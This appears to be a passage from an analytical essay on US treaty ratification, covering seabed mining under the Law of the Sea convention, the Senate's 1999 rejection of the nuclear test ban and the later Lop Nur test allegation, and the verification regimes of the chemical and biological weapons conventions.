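Opponents also objected to royalties, which were a real cost. Article 82 applies to oil, gas and minerals from a country's own continental shelf where it extends more than 200 nautical miles from the coast. The country pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1 percent of the value in the sixth year. The rate rises by one point a year to 7 percent in the twelfth year and stays there. If a field yielded the same value every year for twenty years, the country would pay 4.2 percent of the total.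 The Authority passes the money on to other parties, so Americans would be sending oil revenue abroad through a body they did not control. But the American Petroleum Institute, whose members would do the drilling, supported the convention because companies want undisputed title before they invest.

The other supporters were also hard to dismiss as idealists. Six four-star officers testified in favour of the convention in June 2012, and the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers backed it. The officers wanted the Navy's rights of passage to rest on a treaty rather than on customary law, which other states can try to change. Opponents correctly replied that the Navy had managed without the treaty for thirty years, so a senator could vote no without visibly harming the fleet.

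Seabed miners had more to lose from the United States staying out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*, the United States cannot sponsor companies for the Authority's contracts because it has not ratified the Convention. Lockheed Martin, which held American seabed licences and supported ratification, got round this in 2013 by obtaining a contract through a British subsidiary.

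Industrial lobbying explains very little here, because the organised industries and the armed forces were mostly on the losing side. Campaign groups with no business to protect did matter, and they could succeed because they needed only 34 senators to block ratification.

The 1994 revisions won over governments that had objected to particular clauses, but not the U.S. Senate, where a blocking minority disliked the idea of an international body that licenses mining and distributes money. Negotiators could not have satisfied that minority without abolishing the Authority. The delay may also have mattered. The Senate might have approved the 1994 text if it had received it in 1982, although Reagan's diary suggests that he would never have sent it.

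### Mining under American law

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to start granting licences for seabed minerals in both American and international waters (S&P Global, 2025). The legal basis for the international licences is the 1980 law, which Congress intended as a stopgap. One of its provisions applies only "until such a Treaty is concluded" (Justia, *2017 US Code*, 2017). The law firm Clifford Chance's *The race to mine the seabed* (2026) describes the order and a later rule from NOAA, the agency that issues the licences, as a regulatory framework parallel to the convention.

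The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days. Its American subsidiary asked for two exploration licences and a commercial mining permit, according to Inside Climate News' *Nations Denounce Deep Sea Mining Company's Bid to Exploit Metals*. The company has proposed bringing up 3 million to 20 million tons of nodules a year (Michigan Public, 2026). Two of its other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already hold exploration contracts with the Authority for many of the same areas.

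Other companies followed, and *'Dot-com boom'?* (Northey, 2026) reported that by May 2026 eight companies were seeking American permits for domestic or international waters. An October analysis in The Maritime Executive, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, found that companies' claims under American law in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone covered about half as much area as the Authority had designated there for mining. Some claims overlap areas that the Authority reserves for developing countries.

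NOAA has moved quickly but had not licensed The Metals Company by early November 2026. It certified an exploration application, and two conservation groups challenged this in court on 30 September, complaining that the agency had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' side). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Later that month the administration awarded exploration leases (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026), but these cover federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

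The Authority has spoken firmly against unilateral mining but acted less consistently. Its secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned in March 2025 that such mining would violate international law, and in July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether contractors such as The Metals Company were breaking their obligations. The company's subsidiaries took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which ruled on 18 July 2026 that the inquiry could continue if it respected their right to due process. That same month the Council found that the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary met the criteria for an extension and extended its exploration contract by five years, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). A company can therefore hold a contract with the Authority while asking the United States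 for permission to mine without the Authority's approval.

The Authority has also been slow to offer an alternative. It has been working on rules for commercial mining since 2014, and in 2021 Nauru triggered a clause of the 1994 Agreement that gave the Authority two years to finish them. The Authority missed that deadline, and its Council will take up the draft again in March 2027. How to share the revenue is still unsettled. Carvalho argued in Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency* that finished rules would make the American route less attractive to companies. She is probably right, but the 46 countries that want a moratorium or a precautionary pause have little reason to hurry.

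The day after Trump's order, China's foreign ministry said the order violated international law. China also has commercial reasons to defend the Authority, since China sponsors more exploration contracts than any other country. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) recorded that, at the July 2026 session, China urged states and contractors to meet their obligations and resisted an open-ended list of standards that the Authority would have to finish before companies could apply to mine. The Authority's members unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive mandate, and some discussed asking the tribunal for an advisory opinion on mining outside the convention.

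No one had begun commercial seabed mining by October 2026. If The Metals Company starts first under an American permit, Article 137 of the Convention will forbid about 170 states to recognise its title to the nodules. The United States can license the mining, but it can't require a smelter in Japan or a customer in Germany to treat the metal as lawfully owned.

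## The nuclear test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion and has 188 signatories, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). It has never entered into force because it still lacks nine required ratifications, including those of all three major powers. Even so, North Korea is the only country that has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. Unlike the Moon Agreement, which became law without the states that mattered most, the test ban isn't law, but those states have mostly kept to it.

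### What the treaty forbids

Each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and to prevent such explosions in any place it controls. The ban therefore covers civilian explosions too, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes. The Soviet Union had set off more than a hundred civilian explosions, for jobs such as digging reservoirs and sealing burning gas wells.

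A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The nuclear powers kept testing underground to develop new weapons, according to *30 years later* (2026), a post by IPPNW, a medical group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. The 1996 treaty also bans underground tests. It has no end date, though a party can leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests".

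A preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the treaty's International Monitoring System. Seismometers record shocks in the ground, and underwater microphones record blasts at sea. Infrasound sensors detect pressure waves too low for people to hear, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO (2026) said in February that 307 of the planned 337 facilities were certified.

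### The 44-state rule

The treaty enters into force only after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The annex lists every country that took part in the final talks and had a nuclear power or research reactor. The list included every country that might plausibly build a bomb, along with countries such as Bangladesh and Peru that had no plans to do so.

The treaty still needs nine ratifications to enter into force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

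Each of the 44 states can block the treaty simply by not ratifying it. If each had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be about 41 percent (0.98^44). At 95 percent each, it would be about 10 percent. In reality, the states' decisions are not independent. Osugi (2026) recalls in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the treaty's supporters have long hoped American ratification would set off a domino effect among the other holdouts. But when ratifications depend on one another, each holdout can also wait for another to go first.

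The negotiators chose such a demanding rule because Russia, China and Britain did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to start. A list based on reactors included those three without singling them out.

India had called for an end to testing since 1954, but it strongly objected to the treaty because it also wanted the nuclear powers to accept a timetable for disarmament. It argued that without one, they could keep their arsenals and continue improving them with computers and laboratory experiments, while countries that had barely tested could not catch up. India announced in June 1996 that it would not sign, but the draft still listed it among the countries that had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. Indian diplomats complained that this rule tried to force a sovereign state into a treaty it had rejected. They also feared that a clause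 providing for conferences to speed up ratification would be used to justify sanctions.

The list imposed no legal duty on India, but it was meant to put political pressure on it, so the complaint was fair. The talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so India could block the text there in August. Supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

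### How the Senate rejected it

President Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, and he sent it to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and had also refused to take up the Law of the Sea Convention, would not consider it until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, one on missile defence and one on climate. The treaty sat for two years without a hearing.

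In the summer of 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked for hearings, and one of them, Byron Dorgan, threatened to hold up other Senate business until the treaty got floor time. Meanwhile, Republican opponents had been counting votes. According to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, Senator Jon Kyl later said that 34 senators had agreed by 14 September to vote no. If he was right, opponents already had enough votes to defeat the treaty.

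The Democrats did not know this. On 22 September they met to consider whether the majority leader, Trent Lott, might respond to their pressure by calling a quick vote, and they thought it unlikely. He did so a week later. The Democrats could accept a vote within days or probably wait until 2001, and they accepted on 1 October.

The schedule allowed 14 or 18 hours of floor debate, depending on the account. Committees held three days of hearings, only one of them in Foreign Relations. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, the White House complained that START I, a 1991 treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, had received 19 days of committee hearings.

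The most damaging document was a letter of 6 October from six former defence secretaries: James Schlesinger, Melvin Laird, Donald Rumsfeld, Caspar Weinberger, Frank Carlucci and Dick Cheney. They argued that without tests, confidence in American weapons would inevitably decline over the decades. They also pointed out that the treaty does not define a test explosion and has no end date. The serving defence secretary, William Cohen, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff testified in favour of the treaty.

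The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories gave testimony that both supporters and opponents of the treaty could use. On 7 October they told senators that maintaining the arsenal without testing meant entering "uncharted waters", with no guarantee of success. Under questioning they said they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the programme that was to replace tests and adopted six safeguards. One safeguard stated that the United States was ready to leave the treaty if officials could no longer certify an important weapon. The next day the directors said in a joint statement that they were confident the arsenal could be maintained, but by then most of the senators whose votes the treaty needed had committed to opposing it.

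By early October both parties could see that the treaty would fail, and 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote. But Lott's schedule rested on unanimous consent, so any senator could refuse to change it, and a handful did. Lott had wanted Clinton to promise to leave the treaty alone for the rest of his presidency in return for a delay, but Clinton would not. A last procedural attempt to put off the vote failed 55–45 on party lines. On 13 October the Senate voted 48 for and 51 against, with one senator voting "present", which left the treaty 19 votes short. Four Republicans voted yes.

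Kimball (1999), in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*, attributes the treaty's defeat to Republican hostility to Clinton, whose impeachment trial had ended that February, and to the White House's failure to campaign until it was too late. Kimball had lobbied for the treaty, but the evidence for both claims is good, since opponents had the votes before any witness spoke. Party loyalty doesn't fully explain the vote. Richard Lugar, who later championed the Law of the Sea Convention against much of his own party, complained about the rushed debate and still voted no. The schedule probably lost the treaty some votes, but a slower one would still have had to win over senators who were already committed to voting no.

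No industry lobbied against the ban, and a June 1999 poll that Kimball cites found 82 percent of Americans in favour. The opponents were senators and former officials who thought the treaty was bad for national security. Their arguments are easier to judge now than in 1999.

### Could anyone detect a small test?

Senators opposed to the treaty said the United States would comply while its rivals tested in secret. The Central Intelligence Agency could not tell whether Russia was carrying out low-yield tests at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. Clinton conceded such tests were hard to detect. His officials replied that a test small enough to escape notice would not matter militarily, and that the treaty would add sensors and inspections the United States would otherwise lack.

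Most of the monitoring network did not exist in 1999, and it was only partly built when North Korea held its first nuclear test in October 2006. The yield was below one kiloton (a thousand tonnes of TNT), but seismic stations around the world recorded the shock, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon that matched the test. The network has detected all five North Korean tests since then. American seismologists measured the last, in September 2017, at magnitude 6.3 (Phelan 2026, *North Korea’s Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines*).

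This is good evidence that the network works. It is weaker evidence that the network would catch a cheater, because North Korea announced its tests and wanted credit for them. A government trying to hide a test could "decouple" it by hanging the bomb in a large underground cavity, so that much less of the energy reaches the rock as a seismic wave. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb is packed tightly in rock, which carries the shock to distant sensors.

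The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined this in 2002 and 2012. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarises the second review. The best decoupling on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. The reviewers expected decoupling in harder rock to make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller.

The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more anywhere, so muffling a blast by a factor of 20 could in theory bring a 10-kiloton test below its threshold. But a larger bomb needs a larger cavity. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, gives a radius of roughly 20 metres for one kiloton, which means removing about 33,500 cubic metres of rock. If the volume rises in proportion to the yield, 10 kilotons would require removing ten times as much, and the tester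 would have to dispose of the rubble without being detected by satellite. Radioactive gas can also seep out through cracks in hard rock, and the tester cannot know beforehand how well the cavity will muffle the blast. For such reasons, the 2002 review judged that nobody could confidently hide a test larger than one or two kilotons.

Treaty supporters were therefore right that large tests could be detected, though small ones might escape detection, as opponents argued. The claim that small tests don't matter was too strong. The 2012 review found that tests below 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could help a country improve its implosion designs and prove that compact weapons work.

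Such tests would help some countries much more than others. The United States has carried out more than a thousand tests and China 45. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, notes that Chinese scientists would probably learn more from each new test than Americans would. A ban that everyone obeyed would preserve the American lead, so it is harder to explain the Senate's refusal to ratify the treaty as an attempt to keep testing available for future use.

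### Would the weapons still work?

The plutonium in a warhead ages, and so do the explosives and electronics around it. Lott and Kyl cited a 1987 report from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which found that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three quarters of those cases, testing had revealed the problem.

Treaty supporters preferred a 1996 study by the three laboratories, which listed some 830 defects found in the stockpile between 1958 and 1993. Tests had revealed fewer than 1 percent of them. Technicians found the rest by taking weapons apart and inspecting them. All but one of the defects found by testing were in weapons that entered the stockpile before 1970.

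The two figures conflict less than they seem to. One counts whole designs and the other counts single defects, so eight serious faults in eight designs would make the first figure large and the second tiny. The date matters more, because the mistakes that testing exposed were in early designs, which the military had retired by 1999. In 1995 a panel of senior scientists known as JASON concluded that the remaining types were safe and reliable. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, told the Senate that parts could be rebuilt to the original specifications any number of times and would be as good as new.

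Schlesinger replied that the replacement programme, which relies on simulations, laboratory experiments and inspections, would not be complete for ten years, and that nobody should accept a permanent ban based on a plan. That was reasonable in 1999, but the programme has now had more than twenty-five years since then. The National Academies found in 2012 that the United States was better able than ever before to maintain its weapons without tests, provided the government kept paying for the work.

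Nobody can prove that a weapon works without testing it, so this evidence is expert judgement. But when the Trump administration explained in 2026 why it might test again, it cited Russia's and China's actions and mentioned no fault in American warheads.

### What "zero yield" means

The treaty bans nuclear explosions but does not define the term. Early in the talks, several nuclear powers wanted an exception for very small explosions. In 1995 Clinton decided to support a ban with no exception, and the others eventually agreed. The negotiators left out a definition because writing one would have restarted the argument over which experiments to permit.

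The five nuclear powers say they share a definition of a banned test, based on the chain reaction. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each split causes less than one other on average, the reaction dies out and the experiment is "subcritical". If each causes more than one, the reaction grows by itself and the experiment is "supercritical". The treaty permits subcritical experiments but bans supercritical ones, however little energy they release. The term "zero yield" is slightly misleading, since subcritical experiments release some nuclear energy too. The United States carries them out in tunnels in Nevada, using small amounts of plutonium.

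Opponents in 1999 feared that Russia would read the ban more loosely. But in 2000, Russian officials told the Duma that even hydronuclear tests, which go just past the supercritical point, would violate the treaty. American governments have since accused Russia of carrying out supercritical tests, which Russia denies.

In practice, a permitted experiment and a banned one can look the same from outside. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), a nuclear policy blog, American intelligence detected preparations at China's Lop Nur test site in April 2001, and analysts disagreed about whether China was planning subcritical experiments or low-yield tests. An instrument in the tunnel might have settled that disagreement, which a definition in the treaty would not have done. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the US nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation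 detectors to one another's subcritical experiments.

### Lop Nur and the inspection circle

On 6 February 2026 DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He also said that China had used decoupling to hide its tests and was preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons (DiNanno 2026, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*). China called the charge groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests.

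The public evidence comes mainly from one seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur. At 9:18 UTC it recorded an event that another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, put at magnitude 2.75. China's known tests at Lop Nur from 1990 to 1996 measured between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Seismic magnitude is logarithmic, so the 2020 signal was about 140 times weaker than the smallest of those tests.

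Yeaw said there was very little possibility that the 2020 event was anything but a single explosion. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake involves rock sliding sideways and usually produces stronger shear waves. The 2020 signal had the pattern of an explosion, but small earthquakes can show that pattern too, especially when only one good station records them. It is also hard to determine the location of an event from one station.

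The CTBTO found two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level at which its network can identify a nuclear test. It could not determine their cause with confidence. Its published coordinates place the events nearly 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site.

Decoupling, or muffling an explosion, makes the size of the signal hard to interpret. NORSAR estimated that an ordinary explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes would have produced it. If someone had muffled the blast by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would have been between 60 and 600 tonnes, which fits the American account. The signal would also fit a minor earthquake, which is common in the region.

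CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite images neither supported nor disproved the claim. Kitov reprocessed three days of monitoring data with a method that compares faint signals with recordings of earlier events nearby. He found 30 small events, nearly all missing from the official bulletin. Most happened in places already known for earthquakes or industrial activity, and their timing suggested mining. He did not identify any of them as a nuclear test.

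By March 2026 nobody had announced finding radioactive gas or particles either, which would have been direct evidence. The American government may have secret intelligence, but Yeaw would not say whether it did. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the claim seriously, partly because China has been digging and building at Lop Nur for years. On the public data alone, an explosion is possible but far from proved.

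The treaty provides a way to settle such cases. Any party could ask China for an explanation or request an on-site inspection. If 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council approved, inspectors would arrive within six days of the request and search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gases and other traces. But inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force. The United States can't request an inspection partly because its Senate refused to ratify the treaty, and senators refused partly because they thought the checks were too weak. Until the treaty is in force, its data-sharing duties don't fully bind anyone either. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the organisation's access to Chinese seismic sensors.

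Inspections might have resolved the Lop Nur dispute, as supporters of the treaty sometimes imply, but only if someone had requested one quickly. Argon-37, one of the main gases inspectors look for, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days, so almost none would have remained when the United States made its accusation more than five years after the alleged test. The treaty also limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres in any direction, which is too small to contain both of the locations the CTBTO published.

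The United States and the Soviet Union once got past a similar impasse by letting each other measure nuclear tests before a treaty was in force. A 1974 treaty limited their underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it stalled in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes. In 1988 American scientists used their own instruments to measure an explosion at the Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. The two governments then wrote stronger verification rules, and the Senate approved the treaty 98–0 in 1990.

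Something like this may be possible again. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for such visits. A week earlier, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting decoupled tests. The agency said the experiment was aimed at the type of test it believes China carried out in 2020 (NNSA, 2026).

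Better monitoring may still not win over the Senate. The treaty's monitoring network has grown from a plan to more than 300 working facilities, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again. President Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification but never had enough Senate support to try. If weak verification had been the main obstacle, some of the opposition should have faded as the sensors improved.

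### Russia takes back its ratification

Russia ratified the treaty in June 2000, less than a year after the US Senate rejected it. Russia kept its ratification in place for 23 years, although the United States had not ratified the treaty and it was not in force. In November 2023 President Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification, which both chambers of parliament had passed with no votes against. He said the step mirrored the American position. Russia remains a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would test only if the United States did so first.

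Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that Moscow blames the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force. That is partly self-serving, since the treaty also lacks ratification by eight other required states, now including Russia. But Russia had received little in return for ratifying early. Because the treaty takes effect only after every required state ratifies, Russia's ratification gave it no right to inspect anyone, and it lost little by withdrawing.

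On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses why his meaning was unclear. The Department of Energy handles nuclear tests, and some listeners thought he was talking about missiles. In response, Russia's defence minister proposed preparing to test at Novaya Zemlya. In February DiNanno said that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests with a nuclear yield, which suggests that the threat covers real explosions, though perhaps very small ones.

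The Arms Control Association said the United States had taken no active steps towards an explosive test by September 2026, and thought the White House was still exploring its options. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) interviewed experts who expected other countries to follow an American test with tests of their own and use the opportunity to catch up.

### The moratorium

Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1996, or about 40 a year. Since India and Pakistan tested in 1998, the only acknowledged tests have been North Korea's six. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Russia and the other four countries now observe voluntary moratoriums, and the United States kept to its own after the Senate rejected the treaty.

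The treaty is only partly responsible for the halt in testing. Three of the five had stopped before it was finished, and Congress had imposed the American pause by law in 1992. The Cold War was over, and the United States in particular had enough test data to rely on simulations. A government that doesn't need to test gives up little by promising not to. China is stronger evidence of the treaty's influence, because it had carried out far fewer tests and has since expanded its arsenal from around 200 warheads to about 600. It has made a real sacrifice if it has not tested since 1996. Even if the American allegation is true, China still valued the norm enough to hide a small explosion.

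The monitoring network also deters large tests reasonably well, even without inspections. A government that tested a full-sized weapon would expect to be caught within hours, and it would give its rivals an excuse to do the same. The network does less to deter very small tests, which the United States, Russia and China now accuse one another of conducting or threaten to conduct themselves.

A moratorium is also easier to end than a treaty. A party to the test ban would have to give six months' notice and explain what extraordinary events had forced it to leave. Trump announced his change of policy in a social media post.

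## Chemical weapons inspections accepted, biological weapons inspections refused

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets international inspectors into private chemical plants and, in principle, into any other site in a member state. The US Senate approved it in April 1997. In July 2001 the United States refused a similar system for biological weapons, and the treaty banning them still has no inspectors.

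The two cases are unusually easy to compare because the United States had given up both kinds of weapon before it had to decide about inspections. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and Congress ordered the destruction of most of the chemical stockpile in 1985. Neither agreement would have taken away a weapon that Washington still wanted, so reluctance to limit future uses can't explain why it accepted chemical weapons inspections but refused biological ones. The remaining explanations are lobbying and verification.

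### How inspectors check the chemical industry

The convention bans making, holding and using chemical weapons, and members must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks compliance. It has 193 member states (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024), including all three major powers.

A ban on every chemical that could help make a weapon would close much of the chemical industry. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be turned into mustard gas in one step, but manufacturers also use it in inks and dyes. The convention therefore bans chemicals only when someone intends them for weapons. It sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules, and also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

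| Category | Example | Peaceful uses | A plant must declare | Routine inspections cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | Nearly any production; a whole country may hold 1 tonne at most | All declared plants |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks, dyes | More than 1 tonne a year (less for a few very toxic chemicals) | More than 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
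| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Many | More than 200 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |

Governments collect these declarations from companies every year and pass them to the OPCW. In a routine inspection, inspectors compare the declaration with the plant. They read the records of what came in and went out, check that the equipment suits the declared process, and may take samples. A plant can't make ten tonnes of nerve agent without using up tonnes of other chemicals, so a gap in the records is a warning sign. Schedule 2 plants get 48 hours' notice and Schedule 3 plants get five days.

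Routine inspections cover only the sites that a government has declared. A member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere else, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. Under the nuclear test ban, members must vote to approve an inspection, so abstaining helps the accused country, whereas under the chemical convention it helps the accuser.

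The Reagan administration had proposed something even stronger in 1984, with inspections "anywhere, anytime". Over the next several years, American officials realised that they did not want foreigners in some of their own buildings. The negotiators settled on a compromise called "managed access". The inspected country must let the team in, but it may first put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can have inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing all of them, and it can limit sample tests to checking for scheduled chemicals. A company with a secret catalyst could therefore allow a test for nerve agent that reveals nothing else. If the country hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a weapon.

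### Industry support and the 1997 vote

In the 1960s American chemical companies lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using poison gas in war. But Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnam, badly damaged the industry's reputation. By the 1980s companies were refusing to help make new nerve gas weapons and were advising the diplomats negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention.

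Companies also took part in trial inspections before the treaty text was final. Will Carpenter, a Monsanto scientist, was one of the industry's main representatives in both the trials and the negotiations, according to CSIS (2004). The trials meant companies could find out which records and pipes would reveal secrets while there was still time to ask for protection.

They then lobbied for approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* lists four trade associations in favour. These include the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented companies with more than 90 percent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, and PhRMA, which represents drug companies and would later object to parts of the biological protocol. The chemical companies also had money at stake, because from 2000 the convention would ban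 trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The industry estimated that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in exports.

Opponents had their own business witnesses. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) warned that up to 8,000 companies might face new reporting duties, while supporters put the number at about 2,000. It also argued that companies could lose trade secrets, citing the government's trial inspections. Early experience favoured the supporters. In September 2000 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified that the first seven American companies to receive inspectors had generally been able to protect their secrets (*Arms Control*, 2000). Seven companies is a small sample, but their experience is better evidence than either side had in 1997.

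Even with this support, approval took more than three years. President Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993. The Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval in 1996, but the administration called off a floor vote that September because it lacked the votes. Jesse Helms then held up the convention until Clinton agreed to reorganise the foreign affairs agencies as Helms wanted.

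The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats voted yes, as did 29 of the 55 Republicans. If eight of those Republicans had switched sides, it would have failed. Industry support probably mattered, since it made the treaty much easier for pro-business senators to defend.

The bargaining over conditions mattered as well. Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, wrote that the Senate and his administration had spent several months preparing the resolution together. When the same president brought the test ban to a vote thirty months later, senators had less than two weeks and no such package to vote on. The resolution of 1997 contained 28 conditions, which the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* goes through one by one. Several protected companies or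 limited the cost:

- Samples that inspectors take in the United States may not go to foreign laboratories.
- If an owner refuses entry, the government must get a search warrant, and for a challenge inspection it must be a criminal one.
- The United States will pay no more than $25 million a year towards the OPCW's regular budget, adjusted for inflation, unless Congress agrees to waive the cap.
- If an OPCW employee leaks an American company's secrets and keeps legal immunity, the United States withholds half its dues.

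The two sides also dropped five conditions that would have prevented Clinton from ratifying, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify.

The surviving conditions did some damage to verification. Inspectors who find something suspicious would want independent laboratories in other countries to test it, but samples can't leave the United States. Congress went further in 1998 with a law that allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention doesn't contain. The United States was also violating the treaty in 1999 because its industrial declarations were late, which, as the Acronym Institute pointed out, made its criticisms of other members less credible. The other members tolerated this, presumably because they wanted to keep the United States in the treaty.

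### The Soviet germ programme

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile purposes, but the treaty doesn't require them to declare anything. A member that suspects another can only consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now. Few governments objected to these terms at the time. Most generals considered germs slow and unpredictable weapons, and the United States had already renounced them.

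The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and drugs but did much of its work on weapons. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together formed the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff working on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

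In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. American officials suspected what had happened. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. Because there were no inspectors to send, the argument went on until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed. Wasil and colleagues credit defectors with exposing it. The first important defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who fled to Britain in 1989.

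There is some evidence that inspections would have caught the Soviet programme. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Although their hosts had cleaned up and lied to them, they saw chambers built for testing explosives with germs, and far more production capacity than the cover story could explain. But Pasechnik had already told them where to look and what to ask. Visits may therefore expose a large programme if inspectors have intelligence beforehand, which supports challenge inspections more than random ones.

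### The protocol and the American refusal

By the late 1990s the convention had 140 members, including Iraq, North Korea and other countries that worried arms control experts (Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*). In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol to add binding checks. By 2001 they had a 343-page draft full of disputed passages, and the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise.

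The protocol followed the chemical convention fairly closely. Every year, governments would declare relevant sites, such as vaccine plants and biodefence laboratories. Inspectors would make "transparency visits" to randomly chosen declared sites, and other visits to clear up doubts about a declaration. A member could also request an investigation if it suspected a breach.

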